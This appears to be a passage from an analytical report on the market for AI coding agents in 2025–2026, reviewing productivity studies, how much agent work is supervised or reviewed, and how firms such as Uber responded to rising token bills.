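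Review has also become more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, and only 13% did by February 2026. Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

None of this transfers easily to firms. Many public repositories have a single owner and no colleague to review the code. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so an agent's work counts as unreviewed even if the developer reads every line before merging it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents are expensive and that open-source developers may ration them, while an employer often pays for its engineers' use. Most important, firms keep most of their code in private repositories, where they can require a second person's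 approval before any merge, as banks often do.

Private records also have problems. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents acted through employees' accounts. In such a system, an approval under an engineer's name doesn't prove that the engineer read the change.

### Agents on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models, can see how much of its traffic comes from agents. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of all tokens there, or 130.9 trillion a week, roughly seven times the human-driven total. PPC Land reports that the ratio was still close to five in August 2026. Agent traffic overtook human traffic only in February, and by Menlo's count it has since grown 37-fold, while human use has grown fivefold.

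Token counts overstate agents' share of spending, however, because agents reread so much. Renascence reports that nearly 70% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from cached prompts. Suppose those tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every human-driven token costs the full price. Agents would then account for only about 2.6 times as much spending as people, despite using seven times as many tokens. This estimate is crude because it ignores the price of output and assumes that people's chats use no cached prompts.

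The OpenRouter data also include agents that an engineer is watching at every step, and many agents that do something other than coding. Businesses that buy Claude Code or Codex directly don't appear in the data. The figures show that software now sends most of the requests to models on this marketplace, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone is supervising it.

### Features that keep agents running

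Sellers have added many features that make unattended runs easier. GitHub's coding agent works in the background on GitHub's machines and returns a pull request. Each of Cursor's cloud agents has its own virtual machine, so several can work at once without competing for the engineer's laptop. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes the company's goals and loops features, which keep an agent going until it completes its task. Claude Code can run scheduled tasks and check its progress toward a goal without a new prompt, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that these features use tokens while the user is idle.

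*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that an agent's mistakes can do less damage if it runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. This makes it safer for an engineer to allow every command inside the container and review only the output.

Running several agents together multiplies the bill. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, cites Anthropic's documentation, which puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day. Teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session because each agent keeps its own copy of the context. Sellers that charge by the token therefore have an obvious reason to promote agent teams.

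*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what an agent would need before they gave it more autonomy. Two-thirds of the responses mentioned reliability, and 59% asked for firm limits on the agent, a way to observe its actions, or a way to reverse its changes. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". That is a request for unattended work within boundaries, which fits the earlier argument that buyers favour bounded systems.

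These are engineers' wishes, and the people who approve the budget may have different ones. When GitHub switched to token billing, it also gave companies' administrators new controls to cap spending by department or user. Demand for longer runs seems more likely to come from engineers who use agents heavily, including staff at the companies that develop them, than from purchasing departments.

### How much of the spending is supervised

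There is good evidence that businesses still use coding agents mostly for closely supervised assistance. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described how they used agents at work. On enterprise software that customers depended on, they usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks that an agent could finish in what one participant called a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Longer runs of roughly 15 to 25 minutes came mainly from prototype work and unusually advanced users.

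Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off around ten actions. Users who knew the subject well got more independent work from each prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices.

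Even agents that people can leave alone seem to do better when people steer them. Cursor found that about a third of conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request when the user gave a single instruction, compared with more than four in five when the conversation had 12 or more turns. Part of the difference may be due to people giving up early on tasks that are going badly.

But these studies mostly count sessions, and sellers earn money from tokens. In *TraceLab*'s records, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the 99th percentile was $178. The cheaper half of sessions therefore made up at most about 3% of spending, and the most expensive 1% at least 18%. Quick, supervised fixes can dominate the medians and still contribute very little revenue. Usage is also concentrated among customers. The top 10% of Cursor's users consume nearly two-thirds of its tokens, and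 OpenAI reports that the firms in its top tenth generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January.

An expensive session can still be closely supervised, though. *TraceLab*'s averages imply about ten user requests per session, and an engineer who gives instructions all day can run up a large bill. But Anthropic's study of expertise and OpenAI's runtime figures both leave out non-interactive use, in which a script or a schedule starts the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it is probably the least supervised part. No published figure gives the share of spending that goes to unattended runs. The data are consistent with a market in which most customers pay for agents that work alone for a minute or so between instructions, and a small group supplies much of the revenue by running agents longer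 or several at a time.

Running several agents at once also makes supervised work harder to distinguish from unattended work. An engineer with five agents can watch only one at a time, so each works unwatched for at least four-fifths of the time on average, even if the engineer never leaves the desk. Johnston and colleagues found that about a third of Codex's business users ran two or more tasks at once during a week in June 2026, and most of those never ran more than two. At OpenAI, nearly nine in ten users ran tasks in parallel, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

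## What studies show about productivity

Employers buy coding agents because they expect more or better software for their money. If most of those gains don't materialize, spending could fall once employers notice, and so could any research it funds. Measured effects range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as many saved code changes, partly because researchers rarely measure the same thing. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed this literature and counted 187 markers of productivity or closely related concepts, of which a typical study uses five.

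### Randomised trials

People who choose to work with AI may already be more productive than those who don't, so the cleanest studies assign AI use at random. The best-known trial of this kind is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best tools available between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

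The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, their tasks took about 19% longer on average with AI. They were free not to use AI on any task, so at least some of them must have kept using a tool that slowed them down. Economics experts had forecast that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

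The slowdown may not generalize to other developers and projects. The sample was only 16 developers, who knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured productivity matters more for the market, because managers often judge these tools by what their engineers say.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published these results alongside the old ones:

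| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

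If developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss most of an agent's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and an agent would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The true average saving is 27.5%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the 80% saving, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people regardless of AI. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but it treats its own data as very weak evidence of how much, which seems right. The refusals show strong demand, but they don't show that the demand is well founded, given how wrong the first group was about its own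 speed.

Other trials have tested agents more directly, but on a smaller scale or with people who aren't professional programmers. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent, OpenHands, with GitHub Copilot. The 20 participants, all experienced Copilot users, solved 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, according to *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* in the newsletter RDEL. Three of the four researchers held positions at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The study also had no comparison with working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either tool improves productivity overall.

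Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which the company randomly assigned 400 social scientists to receive two months of Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those given Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own published more than those who hadn't, a difference that an ordinary before-and-after study might have mistakenly attributed to the agents.

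*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) could settle more of these questions, but it has no results yet. The researchers registered a one-day experiment in August at a large Indian IT services firm. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with that model and stronger ones. Hidden tests grade the code, and the same models attempt every task alone so that the researchers can measure what people add. Half of the tasks are presented as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague, which are closer to real requests than tidy specifications are.

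Older trials tested code completion. GitHub's own researchers timed 95 developers on a two-hour exercise, writing a simple web server, and found that Copilot users finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this result became the most repeated productivity figure in the material it covers. Later field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Agents do far more than those tools did, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

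### What company records show

Employers seldom assign coding agents at random, so most of the recent evidence comes from records of work, which researchers usually analyse with a method called difference-in-differences. If engineers who adopt an agent go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14, while engineers who don't adopt go from 10 to 11 over the same months, researchers attribute three extra pull requests a month to the agent. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

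Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used the release of Cursor's agent in November 2024 as a natural experiment. The data covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. The main result comes from a far smaller group. The trade publication LeadDev reports that 24 organisations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests once the agent was the default, with eight other organisations for comparison. The rate of undoing or fixing changes did not rise. With only eight comparison organisations, a couple of unusual ones could shift the estimate considerably. Sarkar has since worked with Cursor on a second study.

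*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a smaller gain at Microsoft. The study covered tens of thousands of engineers between 5 January and 29 April 2026, as Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI spread through the company. Early adopters merged 24% more pull requests (interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than predicted by a statistical model of their output without the tools, which used trends among engineers who adopted neither. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a false rollout date three months earlier and found no effect, as expected. The engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools rather than over working without AI.

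Gains were larger in weeks of heavier use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. However, a busy week of coding may cause heavy use of the agent, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern only as an association. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. In their comparison, Copilot CLI came out ahead of Claude Code, 24.9% to 11.4%. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft told most engineers with Claude Code licences that they would lose them and should move to Copilot CLI.

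The most detailed case is a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, with no limit on tokens. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target after ten months.

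AI probably caused only part of that rise. After controlling for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

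People may game a public target, for example by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues looked for this but found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and that features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Conditions at the firm were also unusually favorable to agents, so He and colleagues suggest treating its results as an upper bound. The gains were about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the estimate could easily be due to chance. A bank with forty-year-old systems should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

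An interruption in access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made it possible to test whether these numbers go out of date when a better model arrives. Three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive made it unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users for comparison. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3, which includes zero.

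Hua also looked at ordinary upgrades between Claude models. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. But the data suggest that merging is a poor test of a model, because developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week before the upgrades, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually within half an hour. These figures would not show whether a better model produced better code or let people attempt harder tasks. The study is much stronger evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of productivity than it is for the claim that better models are useless.

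### Why more code becomes only a little more software

Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time, and an agent makes that part three times as fast. The 30% shrinks to 10%, everything else still takes 70%, and the total falls to 80% of what it was. So a threefold speed-up saves 20% of the engineer's time. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is

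1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's week, even an agent that wrote it instantly would let the engineer do only about 43% more work in the same time. An agent three times as fast as the engineer would allow 25% more.

Work in the other 70% of the week may also take longer. If reviewing colleagues' code takes up 20% of the week and now takes 50% longer, because there is more code and nobody remembers writing it, the extra review uses another 10% of the week. That cuts the saving from 20% to 10%, while the agent's share of the bill stays the same.

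Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the records of 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Resolved issues (tasks a team closes in a tracking system once the work is live) and completed projects rose slightly, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The firms' employment did not change measurably.

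The example above suggests that agents may still produce a modest gain. If coding is 30% of the job and engineers do it 30% faster, total output rises by about 7%. Chen and Stratton's study isn't precise enough to distinguish that gain from none, so it doesn't prove that agents aren't worth their price, although some readers have taken it that way. It does rule out the idea that a firm whose engineers write 30% more code gets 30% more finished software.

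Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They estimated the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 |
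| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions | 1.3 |

AI's effect on programming appears transformative when measured in lines of code, but more modest, though still useful, when measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

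They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. Its central number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code *X* and human effort *H*, output would be

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

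If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because by then the human effort is the whole constraint. (The equal weights are chosen here for simplicity.)

The GitHub study has two weaknesses. Developers may pick up a new tool just before starting a big piece of work, and the study only partly corrects for this by matching them with similarly active users from a year earlier. It also leaves out internal business software, which is what most large customers use agents to write. Still, two teams using different data and methods both found that gains shrink on the way to finished work, so that general pattern is probably right.

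At the company with the doubling target, engineers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company responded mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that a project at his firm used to have three or four pull requests open at once and now has more than 20.

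An employer that has paid for coding agents and finds its reviewers overwhelmed has a reason to want agents that need less review. The review bottleneck therefore limits the value of today's agents but makes more autonomous ones more valuable. Firms could also remove the bottleneck by reorganising. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people on the late stages of development. Demirer and his colleagues point out that the computers businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms changed how they worked, so some of the return on agents may be delayed.

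### Code quality and understanding

If agents add hidden faults to a company's software, fixing them later will offset some of today's productivity gains. Simple measures are reassuring so far. At the company with the doubling target, engineers did not undo more changes or make more fixes after merging than before. The researchers call these measures coarse, and they don't capture flaws that no one has noticed. A merge is also weaker evidence of sound code than it used to be when an AI does most of the reviewing.

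*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Afterward, they wrote somewhat more tests, and their pull request descriptions were 77% longer, although agents may have written some of those descriptions. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in how people develop software rather than to agents.

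The main evidence of harm comes from open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study by He's group, followed 806 projects that had adopted Cursor. Developers worked faster at first, but the gain had shrunk by the second month and disappeared by the third, while the code remained more complex. At Microsoft, by contrast, the gain was still about 20% in March and April. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the open-source figures are averages for whole projects, which fall as less enthusiastic people start using the tool. Complexity matters because it slows down whoever changes the code next. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested for this effect by having developers extend code others had written with or without AI help, and found no penalty for the AI-assisted code.

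Experiments give consistent results on a separate problem, how well people understand their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group had an agent that edited the code, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write most of the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about what their programs contained and how they worked. When everyone had to extend their program without the agent, the agent group's lead largely disappeared.

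Anthropic found something similar in its own trial with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar library. PPC Land reports that those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for those without, and finished only slightly sooner. Both experiments had people work with new material for an hour or two, which is when understanding suffers most. A senior engineer who delegates a familiar chore may lose very little understanding. But people who don't understand a program can't easily check an agent's changes to it, so a firm that relies on agents for years may find close supervision harder to restore.

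### Surveys and company claims

Surveys of users give the highest estimates of productivity gains. METR (2026) asked people in technical jobs how much AI changed the value of their work. They put it at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they know how badly developers misjudged themselves in its first trial. A check of respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. The direction of the change is believable because it matches the shift from slowdown to possible speed-up in METR's trials, but its size is much less believable.

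The same person can also honestly give different answers about speed and about value. An engineer at Microsoft described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change that would never have happened without an agent. The change adds to the number of pull requests, but the engineer had previously judged it not worth the hours it would take by hand, so it was worth less than an ordinary piece of work of the same size. Agents encourage a lot of this optional work. Doing it faster is a benefit, but a count of merged changes will exaggerate that benefit.

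DORA, a long-running Google survey programme, covers teams as well as individuals. By 2024, most developers assumed that AI made them more productive, yet *Vibe Coding* notes that organisations' software delivery was becoming slower and less stable in that year's DORA data. The 2024 DORA report predates the wide use of coding agents. Google sells AI models, so it had little reason to publish this bad news.

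The remaining figures come from companies that profit from agents. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, found that firms with the highest AI adoption merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, compared with 1.12 at firms with low adoption. Briefly attributed the difference to AI in its headline, *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*. But firms that adopt AI eagerly may well be younger, have newer code, and merge small changes more often. Chen and Stratton also used Jellyfish's data, but they followed firms over time as they adopted agents, and found an increase of 23%. The difference between 23% and a doubling suggests how much simple comparisons between firms can overstate AI's effect.

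Cursor reports that its users' average weekly output grew from about 3,600 lines of code in January 2025 to 8,600 in May 2026, according to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026). The share of AI-written code that was still there an hour later rose from 76% to 81%. An hour is a short time to test whether code lasts, and Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code were the most inflated measure.

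### Whether the gains justify the spending

A coding agent can be worth its price even if it saves little time. Suppose an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year. At Claude Code's average of $13 per active day, an agent costs about $3,100 a year, so it pays for itself if it saves 1.6% of the engineer's time, or under eight minutes a day. None of the studies from 2026 rules out a gain of that size, and most suggest a bigger one. At this level of use, the spending looks sensible even to someone who is very skeptical of the enthusiasm for agents.

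Heavier spending is harder to justify. At the company with the doubling target, the bill for Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company now needs to save around 5% of each engineer's time, or 25 minutes a day, to break even.

The spending on agents may well be worthwhile. If the main estimate from He and colleagues is right, agents account for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at roughly $60 each before the cost of review. The engineer costs the company around $375 per pull request. The agents are therefore worth the money if the extra pull requests are worth at least a sixth as much as the average one, plus the cost of review, but nobody has measured their value. If the stricter estimates are more accurate, each extra pull request costs two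 to three times as much, and the case for the spending is much weaker. The studies don't support the last doubling of the token budget, because none of them isolates its effect.

Firms do not seem to have waited for this evidence before adopting coding tools. METR published the most rigorous evidence against the tools, its finding of a slowdown, in July 2025, yet Menlo estimates that the coding market is now almost eight times its 2025 size. At Microsoft, the best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was whether nearby colleagues used it. The odds were about three times as high when more than a quarter of those colleagues used it as when none did. At other firms, management made the decision. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt the tools.

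Engineers' own preferences also sustain demand for coding agents. Students in Balepur's study preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding their code less. If good engineers refuse to do half their work by hand at $50 an hour, as METR found, an employer that takes away their agents may lose some of those engineers. In that case, a firm can have a sound reason to pay for agents that don't raise its output, much as it pays for comfortable offices, and this demand could continue even if many more studies show disappointing results.

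Engineers may insist on having an agent, but few would resign over a cap on running ten of them overnight, so their demand protects spending on basic access better than spending on heavy use. *Developers won’t work without AI anymore*, in The Next Web, reports that Amazon has already dropped an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by tokens used, after finding that more tokens did not mean more output. Limits on usage would first affect heavy users, who supply much of the revenue. These users also show the largest gains in the data, but their gains are the hardest to attribute to the agents.

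## What happens when the bills rise

Cost has limited demand for coding agents sooner than doubts about productivity have, because all firms can see what they spend on agents but few can measure what agents add to their output. In the spring of 2026, several large companies found that they had budgeted far too little for agents, and they spent the summer looking for ways to spend less. Some of their methods reduce the work that agents do on their own, while others make that work cheaper and probably encourage more of it.

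### Uber's budget and other overspending

Many articles report that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. The story began with an April interview in which Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The Information's article attributed the overspend to coding tools, particularly Claude Code, and dated it no more precisely than "a few months into 2026".

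Later accounts are more specific but disagree about the length of time and which budget was involved. Fortune (2026) gives four months and refers to the budget for AI coding tools. Quartz (2026) refers to the Claude Code budget. Gergely, in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, gives three months. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, refers at one point to Uber's whole IT budget, which would be far larger and is probably a mistake.

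Uber has not disclosed the size of its AI budget (江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*), so outsiders can't tell how much it overspent. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) writes that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber had also ranked its engineers on leaderboards by how much AI they used. The case is good evidence that a large company badly misjudged its demand for agents, but weak evidence about how much agents cost.

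Uber's next steps are better documented. An Uber spokesperson confirmed in June that each employee could spend up to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August an Uber engineer published a detailed account of the company's costs, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). Weekly requests by agents had grown 9.4-fold since February and weekly users sevenfold, so each user's agents were making about a third more requests. Total spending had been roughly stable since April.

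Uber's unit costs fell, but its total AI bill was still higher in August than in February. With the model held constant, 1,000 requests cost 34% less than at their peak and a session cost 52% less. Some headlines wrongly reported this as a cut in Uber's overall AI costs.

赵's *企业AI账单失控* relays a Bloomberg report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. This is hard to believe, because the sum is about 14% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $3.7 billion over the first nine months of 2026. It is possible, since a few customers supply much of Anthropic's revenue, but nobody can check it without the company's name.

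### Could an agent cost more than an engineer?

In June 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast assumes that developers will use more tokens, that vendors will keep moving from per-seat to usage-based pricing, that light users will become mainstream users, and that model prices will rise as AI companies try to pay for infrastructure and make a profit. Gartner gave no figure for the salary or current costs and didn't specify a country, so readers can't check the arithmetic.

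One can still compare known levels of spending with the cost of an engineer, again assumed to be $200,000 a year. The highest figure below comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses payment data from the company-card provider Ramp. Among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI, the median firm spent $10,200 per employee in October.

| Level of spending | Per month | Per year | Share of a $200,000 engineer |
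|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's average, $13 per active day | $260 | $3,100 | 1.6% |
| The company with the doubling target, April 2026 | $856 | $10,300 | 5% |
| Uber's limit for one tool | $1,500 | $18,000 | 9% |
| Uber's limit for two tools | $3,000 | $36,000 | 18% |
| Median firm in Ramp's top 1%, all AI, per employee | $10,200 | $122,400 | 61% |

If $150,000 of the engineer's cost is salary, the average developer would have to spend more than eight times Uber's limit for one tool for Gartner's forecast to come true. A few firms are already close, but the Ramp figure covers all AI spending, some of which presumably pays for AI features in products those firms sell. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month.

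The assumption about prices already looks wrong. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in a single month. In a second forecast, from August, Gartner (2026) also describes model prices as falling, but expects the cost of each agentic workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028 because workflows will involve more steps. Gartner's forecast of total spending could therefore still be right, but only if employers accept the bill. A firm that pays an engineer's salary for an agent will want roughly another engineer's work in return, and an agent probably could not provide that if a person had to watch each step. Spending on the scale that Gartner forecasts would probably require much more unattended work than firms buy now.

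### Spending caps

A spending cap reduces unattended work more than any other response to high bills, because long and parallel runs use so many tokens. In the June benchmark described earlier, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort cost $4.62 for an 18-minute task, or $15.40 an hour. Ten agents running at that rate for eight hours overnight would cost $1,232, so an engineer with a $1,500 monthly cap could do this only once a month. The same cap would cover one agent for more than four hours every working day, so it would hardly affect someone who supervises a single agent.

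In practice, caps are looser than this suggests. Uber's June limit applied to each tool separately, so an engineer who reached it in Claude Code could continue in Cursor. By August, according to Medisetty, Uber had a shared allowance for all the tools that engineers run themselves, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. Managers could approve more spending.

Uber also keeps separate allowances for what it calls managed agents, which review code, repair failed builds and investigate bugs. Automated systems start many of these agents, and people review the results or handle the cases the agents escalate. Medisetty calls the move from interactive work to managed agents Uber's "core strategic shift", partly because the company can choose the cheapest adequate model for each agent. Pressure to save money at Uber has therefore restrained engineers' own use of agents while encouraging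 use that involves people less.

Other large firms have imposed limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T has restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta is reining in staff spending on AI tools. Walmart is often listed with these firms, but 赵 describes limits on tools for making spreadsheets and presentations, which have little to do with coding agents.

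Gartner advises firms to decide in advance which tasks to leave entirely to an agent, and lists "ungoverned autonomy" among the common causes of overspending. A firm that followed this advice would probably cut some unattended runs and keep the ones it could justify.

### Cheaper models and harnesses

Model routing means sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. At Uber, the main agent in a session often starts subagents to handle well-defined parts of the job, and the subagents now use a weaker model by default. AT&T began using a routing service, and the cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, then fell by as much as 56% while quality fell 2%. The AT&T executive quoted in the newsletter claimed the 56% cut only for some tasks, although Gergely writes that it applied to the company's whole AI bill.

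Many of the cheap models have weights that anyone can download and run, so hosting companies compete to offer them at low prices. Gergely reports that in Uber's tests of automated code review, the most expensive of these models cost $0.30 per review, while the frontier models cost $0.50 to $2.50.

Routing tasks to cheaper models lowers the price of unattended work without reducing the amount, and under a fixed budget the amount can grow a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has downloadable weights, cost $0.35 for an 18-minute task in the June benchmark. At that rate, the $1,500 that paid for one night of ten Opus agents would pay for 16 nights of ten DeepSeek agents. The DeepSeek agents would solve fewer tasks, since the model scored about 50 on the benchmark and Opus scored 77, but that may be good enough for routine maintenance.

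Downloadable models also weaken the argument about research, because the customer's money goes to a hosting company and may never reach a frontier developer. So far the effect seems limited. In Kharazian's data, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before.

Firms can also change the harness and keep the model. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that open-source harnesses have cut some coding bills by as much as 97%. That figure is extreme, but Medisetty's account shows how large savings can arise. When an agent queried a database in the ordinary way, the model had to check repeatedly whether the query had finished, and every answer entered its history. Uber's harness instead lets the model write a short program that waits for the query to finish and returns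 a summary. This cut a trivial query from 903 tokens to 402, and one that returned 50 rows of a very wide table from 1.4 million to 900. The agent does the same work under the same supervision at a lower cost.

### Cursor's price rises

Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and many first felt the effect when they renewed in 2026. Constantin, citing The Information, describes an IT consultancy that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for about $1.5 million to renew at the same usage, then settled for $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might leave Cursor because "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

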